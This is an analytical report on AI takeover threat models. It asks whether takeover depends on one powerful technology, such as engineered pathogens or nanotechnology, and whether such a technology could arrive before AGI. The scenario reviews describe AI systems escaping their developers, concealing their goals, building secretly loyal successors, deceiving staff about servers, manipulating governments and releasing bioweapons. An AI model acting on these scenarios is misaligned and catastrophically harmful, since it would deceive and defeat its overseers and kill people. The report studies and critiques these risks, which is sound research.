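# Extremely powerful technologies in AGI takeoff scenarios, and whether one could arrive before AGI

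## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Writers on AI risk have long asked how such a system, or the people who control it, could take over or devastate the world. Many of their answers involve a single powerful technology, such as an engineered pathogen, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), autonomous drones, or the ability to break into most software. In this report, an extremely powerful technology, or powerful technology for short, is one that lets a small group or a single AI system do as much damage or exert as much control as a state could, with little labour and material. It is unclear how far an AI takeover depends on such a technology. It is also unclear whether an AI system well short of AGI could develop one first,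 in which case the danger could begin before AGI arrives.

### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" comes from technical papers, and its meaning has shifted since, as Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Stricter definitions require a system to do the work of skilled professionals across many occupations. Other people point to a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. ARC-AGI-3, for example, measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on this benchmark with OpenAI-specific supporting software and 62.7% with the neutral version. Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation that runs the benchmark, said that even a score at or near the maximum would not prove AGI. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wants evidence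 of original thought. His "Einstein test" gives a system only the science from before 1901 and requires it to derive Einstein's 1905 papers without hints (程, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 2026).

Researchers and companies disagree on whether the models of late 2026 count as AGI. In September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said the same. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that in October Hassabis still expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence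 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, had arrived, and that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still could not learn to drive in 20 hours as a teenager does. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objected that with AGI nobody would have needed the mathematician to guide the work. On 30 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, still described AGI as a goal, and one without an agreed definition, in an interview reported in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

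If AGI means a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, the sceptics seem to have the better case for now. A model that needs an exceptional specialist to guide it is a very strong tool in that specialist's field, but it may well be a poor one in other fields.

### Takeoff and strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability and influence, whether that takes days or decades. Kaj Sotala lists several routes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. In a hardware overhang, the world already has far more computing hardware than a general AI needs, so the first working program can immediately run in many copies or at high speed. In a speed explosion, fast AI designs faster hardware and then runs on it. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves its own design, and each version is better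 at this than the last. A group of AI systems might also become far more capable together, which he calls a collective takeoff. In a gradual shift in power, companies and governments hand over one function after another to AI. Sotala (2016) notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that sudden and gradual routes can combine, since an AI that has slowly become powerful may still find a way to make a further, sudden gain.

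Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), calls the position that an AI might reach at the end of this process a decisive strategic advantage, "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the level required changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also treats dominating the world as much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may also have to be safe from later attacks.

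That threshold leaves out many disasters, such as an AI killing hundreds of millions of people and perishing in the attempt without dominating the world. Sotala therefore adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophe as ten million or more deaths. He also gives a reason an AI might act at the lower threshold. If two AI systems could each dominate the world after enough preparation, the longer one waits, the likelier the other is to move first. Striking early may therefore be the better choice, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

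A crucial capability is an ability that is enough to give an AI a major strategic advantage, even without general superintelligence. Sotala's examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How skilled the AI must be depends on the world's defences. For example, an AI would need more skill in biological attack to threaten a world with good defences against disease. The capability is separate from the technology it could produce. An AI might be able to design a pathogen, but somebody would still have to make the pathogen, which is the technology.

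### Why a takeoff might need a powerful technology

With those terms in place, the argument about takeoff has four premises:

1. Thinking ability gives control over the world only through some means of acting on it.
2. A fast takeoff leaves no time to amass ordinary wealth, armies and factories.
3. A technology with a huge effect per worker and per dollar closes that gap.
4. Such technologies are possible, and an AI system can reach them mainly by thought.

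I would expect few people to reject premise 1.

A program that reasons better than anyone alive has no power over the world if it cannot affect anything outside its server. The means of acting can also matter far more than intelligence. Sotala observes that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

Premise 2 depends entirely on speed. Ordinary power is slow to build because it consists of physical things. Alphabet alone will spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Mint, and it has an established business to pay for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls electricity the dominant limit on how much AI the world can use. In The National's *'No room for debate' over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026), he forecasts falling costs, but not for the physical side, because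 "atoms are still atoms". If takeoff takes a few weeks, an AI cannot build its own industry in that time. If it takes thirty years, AI systems could earn, buy and build like anyone else, and the case for an exotic weapon largely goes away.

A simple ratio connects this to premise 3. Suppose domination or a catastrophe requires an effect of size E, and an AI system or small group can gather resources R before anyone stops it. The system or group then needs a technology that yields at least E/R per unit of resource. In a short takeoff, R is small and the required yield is enormous, but a long takeoff lets R grow until existing weapons and money are enough. The argument is limited because the four premises don't rule out ways to achieve the same effect without a new technology, such as persuading people who already command large resources.

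The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least direct evidence behind it. The premise claims that the technologies are possible and that finding them takes mostly thought. The Riemann proof bears on the second claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI takeover, argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Zvi reprints his comment in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky compared the result to a private company producing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. Weapons need about 90%, so this uranium is not yet deadly, but the same process may enrich it further.

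The proof supports premise 4 much more strongly for software than for physical technologies, because software can often be tested quickly on a computer. Alpöge released the argument as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. The code ran to more than 17 million lines, according to Inc. Russia, yet Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that two organisations announced they had confirmed it only a day after his announcement. An AI system can run such checks, and test much other software, repeatedly without leaving the computer. The definitive test of a new pathogen or machine happens in a laboratory or in the field, and takes as long as the physical process requires.

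### Why the technology might come before AGI

The takeoff argument starts from an AI that is already general. A second argument, about the order of events, drops that assumption and adds three premises:

5. Reaching a powerful technology takes competence in fewer fields than AGI does.
6. AI systems gain competence unevenly.
7. Laboratory work and manufacturing do not add a long delay.

The conclusion is that a dangerous technology may come first.

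Let A be the date when AI systems reach human level in the last of the fields that AGI covers. Let B be the date when they become good enough in the last of the fields that some weapon requires, and let d be the time that experiments and production then take. The weapon comes before AGI if B + d is earlier than A. Premise 5 gives reason to think that B is no later than A, premise 6 that the gap between them is wide, and premise 7 that d is shorter than the gap.

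Premise 5 sounds almost true by definition, since a few fields are fewer than nearly all of them, but it could be false. Sotala's idea of a crucial capability rests on the same thought. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* places such capabilities anywhere from near-term "narrow AI", which is strong in one or a few fields and weak in others, to full superintelligence. The premise could fail because AGI requires human level in each field, while a weapon may require much more than human level in the few that it draws on. If people have failed for decades to design something, an AI that merely equals them in the relevant science may fail as well, and B could then come after A.

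However, an AI doesn't need to supply every skill itself if a person supplies the missing ones. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and Claude did much of the work near the end, and a malicious expert could divide the work with an AI in the same way. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wants a novel biological weapon needs a model with strong biological abilities, and that the model's weakness in other subjects is no protection.

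There is good evidence for premise 6, that AI abilities are uneven, which people in the field often call jaggedness. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Live Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a set of expert-level mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that span several applications. The size of the gap means little, because percentages on different tests aren't comparable and companies choose which tests to publish. But its direction fits the account of Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, who told an NDTV audience in October that some models were already superhuman in particular fields and still struggled with tasks that people find fairly easy.

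Transformer infers that the first society-scale risks will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". This assumes both that AI abilities will be uneven and that dangerous fields will be among the first where AI becomes superhuman. An AI might as easily become superhuman at geometry and stay mediocre at virology. Yudkowsky's remark about definite tests suggests that the early fields will be those where a computer can check the answer, which include hacking but not most of experimental biology.

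Critics of the ordering argument have most reason to attack premise 7. Inc. Russia notes that researchers in physics, chemistry and biology still have to run real experiments, and that AI cannot shorten them. Even people who expect superintelligence soon accept something like this. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote after the Riemann proof that superintelligence was arriving. According to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), he named specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experimentation in the same post as the main remaining constraints. The delay also differs a great deal between technologies. For example, a fleet of drones needs several factories, while an attack on software needs none.

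Because the conclusion uses the word "may", it requires only that at least one technology satisfy all of premises 5 to 7. If nanotechnology failed to satisfy them, for example, the case for pathogens would be unaffected. But a long list of candidates does not help if they all fail for the same reason, such as needing years of laboratory work.

### Three tests and the example of the atomic bomb

The premises are too general to settle in the abstract, so each candidate technology needs its own examination. Three tests do most of the sorting:

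- Scale of harm or control. Could the technology kill ten million people, Sotala's mark for a catastrophe, or let its owner dominate states?
- Labour and material needed. How many workers, how much money and which scarce materials or machines does it take to make and use?
- Share of the work that is thought. How much of the job is reasoning, calculation and writing code, and how much is experiment, construction and waiting?

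The scale of the atomic bomb was immense, but it is doubtful whether it ever gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. A single bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima in August 1945 and killed around 100,000 people. But the United States had only a few bombs in the first year, and destroying a handful of cities might not have defeated the Soviet Union, which had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army to Germany. By August 1949, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

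The atomic bomb required labour and material on the same scale as its effect. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, cost about two billion dollars at the time and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went into plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium. No small group could have done this, even if it had known the physics.

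Reasoning did play an early part in developing the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, worked out in a few pages that a bomb needed only a small amount of the light isotope of uranium, which they estimated at about a kilogram. A bare sphere actually needs about fifty. Better reasoning alone would not have corrected their estimate, because nobody had yet measured the relevant property of the isotope well enough.

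Intellectual difficulty was a small part of what made the atomic bomb hard to build. An AI system with the abilities of the best physicists of 1940 might have saved the theorists some months, but it would still have needed the measurements, the plants and the workforce. Wang may still be right that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far greater intellectual feat than the bomb, as he claims in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

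## Takeoff scenarios that run through one technology

The atomic bomb required enormous plants. If a takeover scenario gives the AI a weapon that copies itself, such as a pathogen or a molecular machine, the AI needs to make only a tiny first batch. Six of the best-known takeover scenarios include such a weapon, but they differ a lot in how much they depend on it.

These six stories are a selected sample. All of them are famous and go into some detail, and the AI wins in every one. Writers have also described takeovers without any new weapon, so these six can't be used to estimate how often a real takeover would involve one. They also aren't independent of each other. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reprints an early version of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, and Joshua Clymer thanks two of the *AI 2027* authors for conversations that inspired his story. The stories can show which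 problems come up when somebody tries to write down, step by step, how an AI gets from a server to control of the world.

### Removing opposition and becoming self-sufficient

In these scenarios, a technology can help the AI in two ways. It can remove human opposition, so that nobody is left to switch the AI off, bomb its data centres or build a rival. It can also make the AI self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems can keep power, chips and machines running without human workers. A pathogen may remove opposition, but the AI would still need another way to maintain its power supply and hardware.

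People supply the electricity and spare parts that data centres need, so an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably stop running soon afterwards, when the grid failed. When readers suggested that Yudkowsky use pandemics as his example instead of nanotechnology, he answered that an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers on.

An AI that plans to kill everyone and survive has to wait until it can both remove human opposition and keep itself running without people. If it gains the first ability much earlier than the second, it will depend in the meantime on people it could already defeat, and they will have that long to notice the threat. An AI that doesn't care about surviving needs only the first ability, and so does a human terrorist. That ability is much easier to gain, because running an industrial economy takes far more kinds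 of skill than attacking one.

### Nanotechnology does both jobs

In Yudkowsky's story in *AGI Ruin* (2022), O and S are the same date. The AI starts with superhuman ability and an internet connection. It emails DNA sequences to companies that send back proteins, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix them. The proteins form a crude molecular factory, which builds better machines called "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world on high-altitude winds, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

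The essay gives no timetable, but it claims that an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful "independent of human infrastructure", and nanotechnology makes this believable within the story. Machines that can copy themselves using air and sunlight could also build computers and power supplies, so the AI would need no robots, factories or human recruits. Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act, a single action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, also involves nanotechnology.

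This scenario depends entirely on one technology. If such machines are impossible, or take decades of experiments to develop, the AI loses both its weapon and its means of survival.

Bostrom describes the stages more carefully, though he is vaguer about the technology. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself. When it can do most of this work alone, an intelligence explosion makes it superintelligent. It then prepares covertly, making a long-term plan, and may hide its intentions so that nobody shuts it down. Finally, it acts openly. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists the six abilities that Bostrom thinks matter most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. He calls such an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do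 combined. The AI need not start with all six, since great skill at AI research might let it build the others.

The open stage may begin with a strike that kills the human species, using a weapon that the AI has secretly developed and put in place. Bostrom mentions self-replicating biotechnology and nanotechnology as possibilities. In one example, tiny factories all over the world start producing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots at a set time. These weapons are illustrations, and his argument would change little without them. He draws his conclusion "without knowing anything about the detailed means", in a passage that Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020) quotes, and he limits it to cases where the AI has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

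### Robots first, then a pathogen

The other four scenarios involve more than one technology, because a pathogen removes the opposition and the AI then needs something else to keep running.

AI 2027, published in 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, puts self-sufficiency first. In its "race" ending, the fictional company OpenBrain runs about 300,000 copies of an AI, Agent-4, that do research at 60 times human speed. In November 2027 Agent-4 produces a successor, Agent-5, secretly loyal to it rather than to the company. Agent-5 wins the American government's trust through good advice and skilful but ordinary lobbying. In 2028 it persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries then create special economic zones where AI plans the factories. By the end of that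 year the zones produce a million robots a month.

AI 2027 argues that industry could grow very fast under superintelligent management. A modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in about that time. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to replace their AIs with a single joint successor, a deal that is really a bargain between the AIs. Only in mid-2030 does this successor release a dozen pathogens in major cities. They spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill most of the few survivors. The summary of AI 2027 gives the same order: the AI acquires enough robots, releases a bioweapon, and then expands industry further.

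The pathogen has little effect on the outcome in AI 2027. The scenario says that people probably lost their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. By 2029 everyone in the story knows that the AIs could overpower them. The AI kills people because they are in the way of its factories. It has had years to gather resources, so it can succeed with a much less powerful weapon, as we would expect from the ratio of effect to resources in the takeoff argument. The robot economy matters more, but it needs trillions of dollars and the cooperation of two governments, so it isn't a powerful technology in the sense of needing little labour and material.

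*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), also introduces robots before the pathogen, but their role is to spread it. In what the paper calls a simple path to catastrophe, somebody releases a capable AI agent without safeguards. The agent hacks humanoid robots of the kind that several technology companies are developing for warehouses, factories and homes. It then designs a mixture of bioweapons, and the robots spread them. With people unable to respond, the AI rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, over periods that may be far longer than a human life.

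The paper tells the whole story in one paragraph and doesn't explain what keeps the AI's computers on between the attack and the rebuilding. A robot that can carry a pathogen into a station may be unable to run a power grid, so O may come well before S. How serious this problem is depends on the number of robots and on the AI that controls them. Yudkowsky told one reader that existing robots under a moderately smart AI could not rebuild a collapsed world economy, but he expected that a superintelligence could do it with the same robots. If he is right, his own scenario doesn't strictly need nanotechnology either.

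### A pathogen first, then robots

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a story by the AI safety researcher Clymer, an AI called U3 attacks long before it can do without people. U3 has secretly taken control of its maker's data centres, and it also runs hidden clusters of chips, which it pays for with remote jobs, trading and scams. Rival AIs are catching up, so U3 can't wait for governments to put it in charge of their armies. It looks instead for a weapon it can make in secret, and Clymer notes that a self-replicating one is the natural choice.

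U3 sets up biotechnology companies whose staff think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. In about four months it has a mould made of mirror life. This is a hypothetical form of life whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, so immune systems may fail to recognise it. U3 then uses forged messages to start a war between the United States and China, and releases its pathogens after both countries have used up most of their long-range missiles. (The dates are inconsistent, since the war starts in July 2026 but the release two weeks later is dated June.) By January 2027 only 3% of people are alive.

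Clymer describes the pathogen as "an equalizer" because it reduces people's physical control to the AI's low level. The pathogen is not enough by itself. People still outnumber robots by a million to one when U3 makes its plans, so U3 needs human workers. It gives vaccines or protective suits to criminal groups and cult leaders whom it can manipulate, and they work in hidden industrial bases under constant surveillance. Robots do not outnumber human workers until 2031.

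The story uses these recruits to close the gap between O and S, and they may be its weakest part. One commenter objected that 3% of humanity couldn't maintain all the industry an AI requires. Existing chips and generators would last for a while, so U3 wouldn't need the whole economy at once. But it would have to use a small workforce drawn from gangs and cults to restart advanced chip production before too many of the old chips failed.

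The story in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) uses a pathogen for yet another purpose. A company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, which SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes as an advanced reasoning model. Sable has abilities that the leading models of the time lacked, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists this way of reasoning and the book's multi-wave pandemic among the things that its video version changed.

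Sable escapes from the company's control and causes the pandemic, but it still needs some people alive. Its virus leaves many of the infected with cancer. The search for cures and the shortage of workers lead people to give AI more computing power and build more robots, which will make Sable self-sufficient. The pandemic also weakens opposition. Molecular machines come only later, when Sable has become far more intelligent. This order of events differs considerably from Yudkowsky's 2022 story, in which nanotechnology did everything.

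| Scenario | What the AI starts with | Technology it obtains | How long it takes | What removes opposition | What makes the AI self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | A seed AI that improves itself | A secret weapon, possibly self-replicating | No dates | A surprise strike | Its general skill at technology and making money |
| Yudkowsky (2022) | Superhuman ability and internet access | Molecular machines | No dates | Machines in the blood kill everyone at once | The same machines |
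| AI 2027 (race ending) | About 300,000 superhuman researchers inside a leading company | Robot factories, then a dozen pathogens | About two and a half years from Agent-5 to the attack | Political influence, then pathogens and drones | Robots, before the attack |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | One capable agent without safeguards | Hacked robots, then pathogens | No dates; rebuilding may outlast a human life | Pathogens that the robots spread | Slow rebuilding after the attack |
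| Clymer (2025) | Secret control of data centres, and money | Mirror-life mould and other pathogens, then robots | About four months to the mould; robots outnumber workers by 2031 | A war, then pathogens | Human recruits at first, robots later |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | An escaped reasoning model | A pathogen, then robots, then molecular machines | Long enough for several waves of pandemic | A pandemic, then more advanced technology | Robots that people build to replace lost workers |

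Only Yudkowsky's 2022 story depends entirely on one technology. Clymer's story requires the pathogen, but the pathogen wouldn't be enough by itself. *AI 2027* would end in much the same way if the AI used only drones.

### Lower bounds and forecasts

Authors can choose a technology because they expect it, or because it is a simple example of a more general point. Yudkowsky says his story is the second kind, and calls it a "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone. If a person can think of a plan that would work, a much more able mind could use that plan or find a better one, so the person's plan sets a minimum, though an actual superintelligence would probably do something else.

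Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the phrase "lower bound" to physics, arguing that living things show the least that molecular machines can do. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that algae are already tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Evolution can change a design only in small steps that each help the organism, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a good engineer could improve on its designs.

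Because Yudkowsky offers his plan only as a lower bound, he has to show that it could succeed, but not that an AI would choose it. If self-replicating machines of diamond-like material are impossible, the plan sets no minimum, and the argument has to fall back on the next plan that would work.

The argument also assumes that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questioned this in his review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing people to a person facing a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse, since much larger increases in brain size before humans appeared had brought no such gain in power.

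*AI 2027* is much closer to a forecast. Its authors wrote it by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", and they say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, but they become less confident as the story goes on. From October 2027, well before the pathogens of 2030, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best people in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

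Clymer calls his story his "worst nightmare" and says that it isn't a prediction. He was 22, had not studied biology seriously since high school, and thought his guesses were probably wildly off, so the four months his AI takes to create mirror life are not evidence of how long the work would take. He reports that researchers in 2024 thought mirror life was at least a decade away, which makes his AI about thirty times faster. Hendrycks and colleagues call their path "only one simplified baseline" and add that other plans might be quicker and rely less on robots.

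In *Resources for Part II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why a detailed story makes a poor forecast even when each step is plausible. Each added detail lowers the probability of the whole story. Ten independent steps at 80% each, for example, leave a probability of about 11%. They argue that the outcome can still be easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same place. This reasoning is sound as long as the paths don't share an assumption that could fail, but the stories do share some. In all of them, for example, human defences don't improve fast enough to matter.

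In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputed that assumption. He argued that a world that had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 would not be helpless against infections in mid-2030. He thought that people would by then have wearable devices that print and inject treatments in real time. He conceded that his biological arguments didn't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones.

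In the comments on the LessWrong post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied to Buterin's proposal that people should have loyal AI systems on their own machines. He pointed out that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal. A similar reply seems to work for the wearable devices. If the hostile AI designs the medicine and runs the factories, its victims can't rely on either. Buterin's objection is stronger against stories like Clymer's, in which the attacker doesn't already control most of the world's technology, although the mirror-life mould in that story is one of the cases Buterin set aside.

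The setting is easy to change, as the same group has since shown. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, because the AI race at the start of 2026 looked closer than *AI 2027* had assumed.

### Whether vivid technologies distract readers

Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries think that using nanotechnology as his example hurts his case. Readers told him that it puts people off, because they must first take a side in a separate and bitter dispute about whether nanotechnology is possible. One reader suggested ten engineered pandemics a month instead, which would need little beyond existing biology. Another had tried a story in which the AI keeps a small human workforce alive by rationing a drug that delays the disease. That reader found that the story convinced people more than nanotechnology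 did, but had tried it on fewer than ten people.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a milder version of the complaint about the book. He called the book's middle part "a specific sci-fi story" in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, but added that it came with appropriate caveats.

Yudkowsky had two answers. The first was his point about manufacturing: a pandemic can't simply replace nanotechnology in his argument, because it would leave the AI with no way to run its computers. He also feared that readers would imagine a film plot in which people beat the disease and track down the AI's hiding place, then argue about that plot and forget that the example was only a lower bound. But critics of the nanotechnology example argue about diamond and proteins in the same way, so his second answer doesn't favour either example.

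Other authors have defended detail for its own sake. Clymer considered skipping the weapon and simply saying that a superintelligence would win, but decided that a "superintelligence of the gaps" wouldn't satisfy anyone. *AI 2027* says that an abstract claim of this sort would have lost much of the project's value. It reports that being concrete taught its writers a good deal about the strategic situation, and it invites critics to write their own branches. Details also give critics something to check, such as who repairs the power stations in Clymer's story.

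Yudkowsky and Soares also reply to critics who find a flaw in one step. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a world with strict controls on DNA synthesis and much better computer security. They expect that a superintelligence would find another way, perhaps by founding a religion, or by buying robots and having them build a secret laboratory. They write that it would most likely use something nobody can anticipate today.

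This argument may well be right about a true superintelligence. But if an unknown method can replace any method that fails, the conclusion depends on how much more capable the AI is than everyone else, rather than on any particular technology. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a weaker system. An AI that is good at biology and mediocre at most other things can't be relied on to invent a substitute if its pathogen fails, so the danger depends on whether that pathogen would work.

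## Routes to power that need no new weapon

An AI might also gain power without inventing anything. Companies, armies and governments already control most of the world's resources, so an AI that came to control them would have little need for a pathogen or a molecular machine. Three well-known accounts describe how this could happen. In one, people hand decisions over to AI; in another, AI systems gain power through their numbers; and in the third, the economy no longer needs human workers.

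### Delegation

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, describes a world where people hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem to make them well, and then find that they can't regain control. He doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI that quickly overpowers everyone.

Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn by trial and error which arguments persuade a voter to support a candidate, but not whether electing her would bring about the society he wants. Similarly, a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may at first get less crime, but the AI may later find that hiding police failures and discouraging complaints works better. People can correct such problems for a while, but eventually the systems become too complex to correct without AI. Many people are getting richer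 in the meantime, so there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A country that deliberately slows down falls behind the others in wealth and military strength.

Christiano says training may also produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, though he doesn't know how often this would happen. Such a system would perform well in training, since that is how it gets influence. The systems would stay helpful until so much depended on automation that people could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems would gain more by grabbing power than by cooperating. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

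In this account, people have already put AI in charge of an army, so the AI doesn't have to defeat one. But people need years to hand over that much control, and Christiano concedes that with a fast enough takeoff he would expect something closer to the stereotype. He expects a slower takeoff, so his account doesn't contradict premise 2, that a fast takeoff leaves no time to amass ordinary power. The chain of failures may be the weakest step, since automated systems from many different makers would not obviously fail together, though they might if most ran on a few underlying models.

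### Numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI would not have to be smarter than people to defeat them. In his blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems cooperate against humanity and that each can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer.

His case depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. For an AI that arrives around 2036, he supposes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one running copy uses 10^14 operations per second:

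10^30 ÷ 10^14 per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and do research on how to run more copies on the same chips.

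People could still switch off the data centres, so the copies would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting one for them. They might also fake a company's view of its own servers so that its staff think the AI is doing normal work. From there, the copies could build military equipment, take over other people's computers or develop a bioweapon, so a powerful technology is one of several options.

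This calculation weakens premise 2 even for a fast takeoff, because the hardware already exists when training ends. If its maker has built enough computers to run a workforce, the AI doesn't need years to amass one. However, 300 million remote workers can't use physical force as soldiers can. They can write software, trade and plan immediately, but they still have to wait for factories to make physical goods. They also start out running on computers that belong to someone else.

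Much of the argument depends on the AI systems cooperating. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will hold each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power doesn't help if the systems share goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together. That is true, but if each AI stays loyal to its owner, the total number of AI systems is a poor guide to who would win.

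Karnofsky also considers a world with only a few AIs, and thinks it could be even more dangerous. Spare computers would be everywhere, and a single escaped AI would have little competition for them. But the AI would have to break into enough servers to start copying itself, so its escape would depend on hacking skill, which is itself a candidate for a powerful technology.

### Economic dependence

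*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power, simply because institutions stop needing them. People have some influence through voting and consumer choice, but also because they are useful. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictatorship has some reason to educate people and avoid angering them too much. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

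If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Wages would fall, and people would have less influence as customers. Governments would get their revenue from AI profits instead of from workers. Machines would replace the police and soldiers who might have refused an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore give their citizens less attention.

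Having the state share out the profits from AI may only move the problem from the economy to politics, because people who live on state payments have less bargaining power over the state. Companies can also spend their AI profits on lobbying against any limits. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Neither outcome requires anyone to attack them, because they have come to depend on institutions that can run without them.

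Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and thinks major social conflict is likely. He borrows a comparison from Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Even the expectation of very powerful AI might set off a crisis, much as a false rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run that ruins a sound bank.

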